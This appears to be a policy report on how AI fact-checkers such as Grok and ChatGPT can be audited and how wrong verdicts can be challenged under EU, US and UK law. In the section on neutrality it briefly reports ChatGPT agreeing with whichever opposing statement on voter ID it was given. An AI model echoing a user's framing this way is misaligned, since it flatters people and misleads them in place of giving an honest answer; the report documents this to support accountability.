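Grok's replies and Community Notes are public on X, so university researchers can study posts that real users have asked about, which no outsider can do for ChatGPT. The studies by Renault, Mosleh and Rand and by Wack and Warren both used such posts.

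| Auditor | Who pays | Who judges the answers | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Donors, foundations and technology companies | Its own staff | Answers to its own questions |
| EBU and the BBC | Public broadcasters | Journalists | Answers to their own questions |
| NewsGuard | Customers, including AI companies | Its own analysts | Answers to its own questions |
| Forum AI | Not stated in its announcement | AI judges adjusted to match experts | Answers to its own questions |
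| Academics studying X | Mostly universities and research funders | Fact-checkers or AI models | Public requests, replies, notes and ratings |

### What a sound audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to measure a chatbot's error rate to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is about *p*, the number of independent claims the auditor needs is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

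For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, auditors would need to check 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 claims. If they repeated the audit many times, about 95% of their results would fall within a point of the true rate. Halving the margin would take four times as many claims.

Percentages from small tests look much more precise than they are. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in response to three of NewsGuard's 30 prompts. Even if the prompts had been independent, the true rate on such prompts could easily have been anywhere from about 3% to 26%. They weren't independent, because NewsGuard wrote three prompts about each of ten claims.

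Repeating the same questions is also a poor way to estimate a chatbot's overall error rate. Full Fact's 22 questions would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot over 70 days, but a chatbot that gets a question wrong one day will often get it wrong the next. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for the effective number of verifiers, 70 of them are worth about two independent answers, and all 1,540 are worth about 43. Repetition is a good way to find out whether answers change from day to day, which is one of the things Full Fact set out to test.

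The claims should also be a random sample of what people really ask. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models on more than 22,000 questions about public services and compared the answers with the government's website. That many questions is easily enough for a precise result, but software generated them. Real users make spelling mistakes, attach pictures and assume things that aren't true.

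The mix of true and false claims in a test matters as much as their wording. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about 20% of false claims and 2% of true ones. A test of only false claims would give an error rate of 20%. If half the claims people ask about are true, as seems to be the case for Grok, they would get wrong answers 11% of the time.

Judges make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when the chatbot is good. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of its errors but wrongly faults 3% of its correct answers. The judge will report an error rate of 7.35%, almost 50% higher than the true rate. Several people should therefore judge each answer separately and then discuss their disagreements. But if three people each spend 20 minutes per claim, checking 1,825 claims takes 1,825 hours, or about a year for one full-time employee.

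The EBU's researchers admit that their test is hard to repeat regularly because it relies on journalists. AI judges are far cheaper, but they may share the errors of the chatbots they judge. A reasonable compromise would be for people to check a random sample of the AI's judgements and publish the error rate.

An auditor should ask each question several times, in separate conversations. If a chatbot gets a claim wrong one time in five, a single attempt will miss the problem 80% of the time. Five attempts would reveal it about two-thirds of the time.

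An audit's results also depend on what it counts as an error. Grok 4 answered 95% of the multiple-choice questions in the test by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) correctly, yet Forum AI found errors in 43% of Grok's answers. The two tests used different models, questions and units of measurement. If 1% of a chatbot's statements are wrong, an answer with ten statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 50 statements has about a 39% chance. An audit should report error rates both per statement and per answer, because a ranking based on whole answers can penalise a chatbot for being thorough.

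Finally, an overall score can hide a serious weakness, such as the much lower accuracy in Hindi in the Stanford test. That test had 350 questions per language, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about three points. Separate results for each combination of ten languages and five topics would require 50 samples of 1,825 claims, or more than 91,000 claims in total. Accepting a margin of three points would reduce the total to about 10,000, which is still a lot but manageable for a well-funded organisation.

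Publishing an audit's test questions lets others check the scoring, but it also lets companies train their models to answer them. An auditor could publish each set only after replacing it with a new one.

### What outsiders cannot see

Auditors often don't know which model they are testing. In the trial it reported in August, Full Fact tested three Gemini models because it couldn't tell which one people were using in the app or online. The free versions of Copilot and Perplexity didn't let the EBU's testers choose a model. ChatGPT's default model changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 between the EBU's test and the publication of its results.

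The British consumer group Which? reported in *Can you trust AI* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work differently from the Gemini chatbot, although both rely on Gemini. Testing through a developer API instead of the public product adds another difference, which OpenAI and Google both cited to dismiss Full Fact's results. Their objection would be stronger if they gave auditors an automated way to test the public product.

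Companies can also update a chatbot without announcing it. If an update raised the error rate from 5% to 6%, an auditor using separate random samples before and after would need about 8,200 claims in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Testing the same claims both times would take fewer. A company could make audits much easier by publishing a dated list of changes and attaching a version number to each answer.

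The biggest gap in auditing is private conversations, where outsiders can't see what people ask ChatGPT, how often it gives a verdict, or whether anyone challenges a wrong one. OpenAI could draw a random sample of real fact-check requests, but outside auditors have to guess what those requests look like.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) could let outsiders examine some AI fact-checking. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health, to pay for independent audits, and to give researchers access to data.

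The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The extra duties that come with designation apply only from January 2027, so they have not yet led to any audits.

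It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audits will cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation applies to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess this part too, as a "related system". Leaving it out would be odd, since chatbots are much less accurate about recent news when they don't search.

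Approved researchers studying systemic risks will be able to request internal data from OpenAI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could use it to request a random sample of fact-check questions with personal details removed, although OpenAI might well object on privacy grounds. Researchers without approval will have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which won't reveal much about private conversations.

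Under the DSA, a company pays an auditor to check whether it has met its legal duties, not to test the accuracy of its verdicts. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so a company could pass if it properly assessed the risk of wrong verdicts and took reasonable steps to reduce it.

### Action against X and Grok

X already has these duties, and they extend to Grok's role on the platform. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that X has used Grok in various ways since 2024, including to add context to users' posts, and must therefore assess the risks. The same reasoning should apply to Community Notes written by AI, because Community Notes are part of X. A Commission investigation that covers the effectiveness of Community Notes began in December 2023, long before AI wrote any.

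In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that the violations included misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate advertising archive. The decision also covered insufficient data access for researchers, according to IT-Online. X publishes more about Community Notes than most companies do about their AI verifiers, yet the Commission found that it had broken the law on access to other data.

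On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal case to examine whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The main concern is illegal content, such as manipulated sexual images, rather than incorrect fact-checks. Even so, a ruling that X should have assessed Grok before releasing it could affect how platforms introduce AI fact-checkers.

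Most other chatbots are less exposed to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). When the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, it had not designated Claude, Perplexity or the separate Gemini app, although the law does cover Google's AI Overviews as part of Google Search.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that build general-purpose models, whether or not their chatbots have 45 million users. These companies must document how they trained and tested a model, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. But the Act doesn't list fact-checking as a high-risk use, so it doesn't require companies to demonstrate an AI fact-checker's accuracy before releasing it.

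The Act also requires disclosure when AI writes text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. AI-written Community Notes may not qualify for this exception. Volunteers rate the notes before the public sees them, but it is unclear whether X or anyone else takes editorial responsibility for their content.

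### The United States and Britain

The United States has no federal law like the DSA, and a law penalizing wrong chatbot verdicts would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Private groups therefore do most of the auditing. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models on questions about American elections, whose rules can vary by county. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found in two rounds of tests that AI platforms did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. Such groups can warn the public, but they can't compel companies to share their data.

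Britain has more regulation, but little of it concerns accuracy. The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots but focuses on illegal content and the protection of children. In Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, says the government regulates AI through principles rather than detailed rules because it supports innovation.

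The British government has influence as a customer. It has agreed partnerships with Anthropic and Meta that include trials of AI assistants in public services, according to the Open Data Institute. The government could require suppliers to pass an independent accuracy test and report changes to their models. The institute advises governments against long contracts that would make it hard to switch to a better model.

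### The fact-checkers' code

Human fact-checkers can voluntarily accept stricter duties by signing the International Fact-Checking Network's code. Signatories promise to treat all sides by the same standard, show their sources, disclose their funding, explain their methods and correct mistakes openly. An outside assessor checks whether they comply. Full Fact, for example, discloses its funding in a list of donors that gives the amount and purpose of every donation above £25,000.

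AI verifiers meet some of these standards better than others. By publishing the code of its Community Writer, X explains its method in more detail than most newsrooms do. But most of Grok's fact-checks name no source, and its old replies stay up after it changes its answer.

Forum AI's results also suggest that chatbots don't treat all sides equally. Its AI judges found that almost a quarter of all answers failed a neutrality check. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini failed, they leaned left far more often than right, while Grok did the opposite. In one test, Forum AI gave each chatbot the statement that voter ID laws protect democracy and the statement that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini discussed both without taking a side. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, and Grok took the conservative position both times. An assessor could easily use pairs like this to test any verifier.

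Full Fact wants to hold chatbots to the same standards it expects of people in public life. The EBU argues that AI companies should identify, acknowledge and correct errors as news organisations do, and regularly publish their results for each language and market. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there was broad agreement that independent auditors should have access to AI companies' systems and report to regulators and academics. But he was talking about safety in general, and such an agreement would be voluntary.

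The code would need some changes to work for AI. An assessor can read much of what a small fact-checking organisation publishes. Factnameh published only 92 pieces during the 2026 war in Iran, while Grok receives about that many stock-phrase questions every 17 minutes. To assess Grok fairly, the network would need a large random sample of its answers and would have to repeat the assessment whenever the model changed.

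## How a wrong verdict can be challenged

An audit can show how often a verifier is wrong, but it doesn't help someone whose accurate post has just received a wrong verdict. That person needs somewhere to complain and someone who can change the verdict.

Suppose Maeve, a reporter for a small Irish news site, films floodwater pouring into a care home and posts the video on X and Facebook. On X, a user asks Grok about the video, and Grok replies that it looks AI-generated. An AI note writer then proposes a note claiming the footage shows a 2021 flood in Germany, and raters approve it. On Facebook, a prankster adds a shark to a copy of the video. A fact-checker correctly rates that copy "Altered", but Meta's software wrongly matches Maeve's original to it and labels the original too.

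| Wrong verdict | Who can challenge it | Grounds | How long it takes | What a correction reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's reply | Anyone, by replying to Grok | None needed | About a minute | One thread |
| The AI-written note | Maeve can request a review, and contributors can rate the note | The note is wrong or unhelpful | Hours or days, but X normally fixes the status after two weeks | Every post that shows the note |
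| Meta's label | Maeve, because she posted the video | The rating doesn't fit her video | Days or longer | Her post, or every matched post if the rating itself changes |

### Asking the chatbot again

Maeve can tell Grok when and where she filmed and link to her report. Disputing a chatbot's answer often helps, but after the Bondi attack, users' objections led Grok to drop a correct answer as well as a wrong one. Grok has no good way to confirm Maeve's identity, and someone with an invented story could argue just as persistently.

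A better answer also reaches few of the people who saw the wrong one. Suppose 400 people ask Grok about the flood video and it gets 34% of its replies wrong, as it did with the fake airport clip. If each of those 136 wrong replies got 44 impressions, the median that Bobek and colleagues found, they would appear on screens about 6,000 times in total. If Maeve wins the argument in one thread, the other 135 wrong replies remain posted.

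Someone challenging a wrong verdict may do better to publish their evidence on a page that chatbots can find and ask a fact-checker to confirm it, since chatbots often gave corrected answers after Full Fact published an article. This could improve future answers from several chatbots at once, but it wouldn't change past ones.

Complaining to the company has worked poorly in the cases that reached court. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, tried and failed to correct false statements in Google's search results with Google's own tools. Lawyers for two Munich publishers emailed Google on 2 February 2026 about false claims in its AI Overviews. Google replied the same day that the address couldn't process complaints and sent them to an online form, PPC Land reports. Eight days later a search still produced much the same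 claims, and two weeks after that Google asked for more information. People whose complaints succeed don't need to sue, so these cases can't show how often complaints fail.

### Getting a note taken down on X

X lets the author of a post request additional review of a note. The note's status still depends on ratings rather than a decision by an editor or fact-checker, so a review helps Maeve only if it brings in raters who look at her evidence. Anyone can report a note that breaks the programme's rules, but an honest mistake about a flood probably doesn't break them.

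Maeve has a fair chance of getting the note removed in the first hours and a much smaller one after it has become popular. In the simplified example from the section on Community Notes, 20 favourable ratings gave a note an intercept of 0.41, just above the threshold of 0.40. One "not helpful" rating would lower it to 0.39. A note with 60 favourable ratings would start at 0.52, and it would take 11 unfavourable ones to bring it below 0.40. A hostile group could take down an accurate note in the same way, and making notes easier to remove would help such a group too.

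The note may also appear on posts Maeve doesn't know about. X's developer page *Create Community Notes* describes a setting that marks a note as being about the image or video in a post. X can then show the note on other posts with the same footage. If a wrong note of this kind lost its Helpful status, it would disappear from all those posts.

Some accounts might post screenshots of Grok's reply as proof that Maeve is a fraud. She can request notes on those posts, but she can't count on getting them. Chuai, Zhang and Wang found in *Request a Note* that only 12% of posts received notes that top contributors wrote in response to requests. Raters found these notes more helpful than others, so the problem is mainly that there are so few.

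### Appealing a label on Facebook or Instagram

On Instagram, people can request a review of some fact-check ratings, including ratings that Meta's technology has matched to their posts. They must either have corrected the post or believe the rating is inaccurate. Maeve has nothing to correct, and the fact-checker was right about the shark, so her complaint is about the match. According to Instagram's help page, either the fact-checker or Meta may review a request, so it is unclear who would fix a matching error.

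Meta does not change fact-checkers' ratings itself, according to its *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, so if the rating had been wrong, she would have had to persuade the fact-checker. Myth Detector, a Georgian fact-checking organisation, considers disputes from the accounts and publishers directly responsible for a post and decides whether to keep or revoke its rating. StopFake, a Ukrainian organisation, asks for convincing evidence, according to its *Policy for Corrections* (2024). It usually hears from people after they have corrected their posts, so most who contact it seem to have accepted the rating.

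Meta has given publishers seven days to appeal and asked fact-checkers to acknowledge an appeal within one business day, though not necessarily to decide it by then. There seem to be no published figures on how many of these appeals succeed.

If Maeve deleted the video and posted it again, the strike against the page would remain and the fact-checker couldn't process a correction, according to Full Fact's *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts*. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* lists the possible consequences of strikes, including lower placement for all of an account's posts and, for pages and websites, losing the ability to advertise or earn money. A few incorrect matches could harm a small news site more than Grok could.

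### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives Maeve further rights, but only against some decisions. If a platform makes a post less visible because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms, it must tell the author why, which facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. After that, the author can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body.

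Meta's label probably qualifies, because Meta also shows labelled posts to fewer people. Grok's reply probably doesn't, since it leaves Maeve's post as visible as before. The Community Note is harder to classify. X presents notes as added context, but Elon Musk announced in October 2023 that posts corrected by a note would no longer earn a share of X's revenue. The Act also covers restrictions on payments, so Maeve could argue that losing the money makes the note a decision against her. X could reply that its users judged the post, and that nobody accused her of breaking its terms.

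The EU has designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but this gives Maeve no right to appeal against its answers about her video, because these complaint rules apply to services that host users' posts.

Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body in Dublin, publishes the best figures on how such appeals turn out. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but not X. Since March 2026 it has accepted disputes over warning screens and reduced visibility, so it could consider Maeve's complaint about Meta. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes submitted by people and organisations in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible.

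| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review, which suggests a second look is often worthwhile. But people choose which decisions to dispute, so the figure doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. Users did much worse in misinformation disputes. The Centre overturned 31% of decisions to leave up content reported as misinformation, and it upheld all 12 misinformation removals it reviewed. The Centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, which isn't quite the same as judging whether Maeve's video is real.

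Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and by then few people would still be talking about the flood. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) had said that handling times were down to a few weeks. The Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, which may have slowed it down.

The platforms don't have to comply with the Centre's decisions either. The Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

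### Complaints under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for corrections. Maeve could ask for one if Grok said she had faked the footage. It would be harder to get a correction to "this video is AI-generated", because that isn't clearly a statement about her. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, whether a chatbot's invention counts as personal data also depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

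The Austrian campaign group noyb has filed two complaints that test these rules. The first, in 2024, concerned a person's date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the complaint moved from Austria to Ireland's regulator and was still pending there in late 2025, about 19 months after filing.

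The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered two of his children. noyb filed it in Norway in March 2025, asking the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. Jansen reports that the complaint was with the Irish regulator in October 2026. ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the false story by the time noyb complained, which the group attributes to the chatbot's new ability to search the web.

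The one settlement on record was also slow. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) recorded an amicable settlement of a complaint against OpenAI lodged with the Dutch regulator in October 2023. The Dutch regulator took six months to pass it on, and the whole process took 19 months.

### Defamation suits

A German court has gone furthest in holding a company responsible for what its AI writes. When people searched for the Munich publishers together with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview said the publishers ran subscription traps. According to UTS (2026), the error came from a warning about a different company. On 28 May 2026, just over four months after the false answer was first recorded, the court issued a preliminary injunction with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

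*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court treated the overview as Google's own words, not as a list of other people's pages. The court also rejected Google's argument that links and an "AI-generated" label were enough to warn readers. According to PPC Land's account of the written reasons, some of the claims appeared in none of the cited sources, so the publishers would have had nobody to hold responsible if Google were not liable. Google plans to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*.

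American cases have moved more slowly. When PPC Land covered Wolf River's lawsuit in November 2025, there had been at least six defamation suits over AI output in two years.

| Case | What the AI allegedly said | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | The state attorney general had sued the company | Returned to Minnesota state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol | Settled in 2025 |
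| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had a criminal record and faced accusations of sexual assault | A judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence | Part of it survived in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October |

Wolf River has an unusually strong claim because it isn't a public figure and has evidence of lost business, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the false claims, and the company says it lost $24.7 million in 2024. Yet ten months after Wolf River sued, it and Google were still arguing about which court should hear the case.

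Public figures in the United States must meet a higher standard, proving that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A documented complaint can help, because the company can no longer say that nobody told it. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says he first alerted Google in December 2023 and wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025. According to the judge's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), his complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made after those letters. The judge accepted his allegations only to decide whether the case could continue.

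Starbuck's earlier case against Meta ended without a ruling that could guide anyone else. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describes it as settled, while Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says he dropped it. The two accounts are compatible, since plaintiffs usually drop a case after settling.

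James Keene also alleges that the falsehoods continued after he complained, until at least late September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google argued in January that its disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact (Mealey's *Google* (2026)), though it puts these answers at the top of its search results. American law shields websites from liability for what their users post, but the law professor Eugene Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that this protection doesn't cover AI-generated text.

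A lawsuit would make sense for Maeve only if Grok had accused her personally and she had lost work over it. Even if she won, the company might only have to stop repeating particular statements about her.

### When an appeal is only a formality

Researchers who study contestable AI ask whether a challenge can change the outcome. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found recurring features, including explanations of the system's behaviour, requests for human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. An appeals form without these features lets people object but gives them little to support their case.

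Adding an appeal may not make a process feel fairer. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several designs for appealing against a moderation decision. Participants rated the system as no fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy with any of these designs than with no appeal. The experiment measured people's perceptions, so it doesn't show whether appeals correct mistakes.

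Users formally won all 7,378 default decisions, but nobody independent looked at the content, and many users told the Centre that they were frustrated. For Maeve's appeal to be effective, someone with the authority to change the verdict would need to examine her original file and act while people still cared about the flood. The correction would also have to reach the copies.

### Proposals for better appeals

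The easiest reform would be to make verifiers publish the grounds and sources for each verdict. X already requires notes submitted through its developer interface to include a source link, so Maeve can open the page about the German flood and point out that it shows a different building. She can't do that with most of Grok's answers, which name no source. The main objection is that a link can look like evidence even when the page doesn't support the verdict. Wolf River says that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim about a lawsuit. A useful rule would therefore require verifiers to quote the exact passage they relied on, or to identify the detail in the video on which Grok based its verdict.

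A right to human review would cost more, though perhaps less than companies fear. If people challenged 1% of the roughly 8,000 stock-phrase questions that Grok receives each day, and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 27 hours a day, which is enough work for four full-time reviewers. If people challenged 10%, it would take nearly 40 reviewers. The Digital Services Act already requires human involvement in some complaints, so the idea is practical. But a reviewer who has 20 minutes and sees only the AI's summary may simply approve its verdict. Complex claims would take much longer, but reviewers would have more time for them if they reviewed each disputed video once instead of each reply about it.

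An independent appeals body could help when a company won't admit a mistake. The Appeals Centre's 59% is the best evidence for one. The Centre's experience shows that such a body needs access to the evidence and the power to enforce its decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform pays the body's fees when the user wins, which protects people like Maeve but gives the body a reason to attract complaints.

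Organised groups could also overwhelm an appeals body. Suppose it can decide 1,000 cases a month and normally receives 900. If a group submits 3,000 extra cases in one month, 2,900 will be left over, and the body will need 29 months to clear them with its spare capacity of 100 a month. Large batches aren't necessarily abusive. One non-profit sent the Appeals Centre hundreds of disputes about racist abuse after a football match, and the Centre sided with the non-profit in all 20 cases it had reviewed. But German businesses have systematically used the Act's procedures to remove critical reviews, according to PPC Land. Combining complaints about the same verdict and giving individuals a separate queue would limit the damage without shutting out groups.

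A public log of corrections would let outsiders see which mistakes a verifier keeps making. Each entry could give the old verdict, the new one, the reason for the change and the number of replies affected. This would be cheap for a company that already stores its answers. Signatories of the fact-checkers' code already promise to correct mistakes openly. Companies may resist because a log could become evidence against them in court. A stronger objection is that people like Holmen wouldn't want a permanent public record linking them to an invented murder, but the log could leave out the names of private individuals.

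Notifying people who saw a wrong verdict would do the most to spread a correction. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, Meta already tells users when fact-checkers rate something they have shared, so the technology exists. X could easily notify the 136 people who received a wrong answer about the flood. Notifying everyone else who saw those answers would be harder because X would need to record who saw which reply, and it would still miss people who saw a screenshot elsewhere. Too many notices might lead users to ignore them, so X could limit them to reversals, such as a change from "fake" to "genuine", on posts that many people had asked about.

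The last proposal would require a verifier that is out of service or facing a serious challenge to show another verifier's conclusion. A second chatbot would be cheap but far from independent. If each chatbot is wrong on 10% of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the second will contradict about 55% of the first one's mistakes and about 6% of its correct verdicts. Because the first chatbot's correct verdicts are nine times as common as its mistakes, it will be right in half of all disagreements. Disagreement therefore justifies asking a person to review the verdict, but is not enough to justify reversing it.

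A professional fact-checker, who could phone the care home, would be a better fallback for Maeve's video. But someone would have to fund enough fact-checkers to be available during a flood, including in languages with few speakers. Whoever chose the list of approved fact-checkers would also have real power, and a government could fill it with its own people. Letting users choose among several fallbacks could reduce that danger, though many would probably keep the default.
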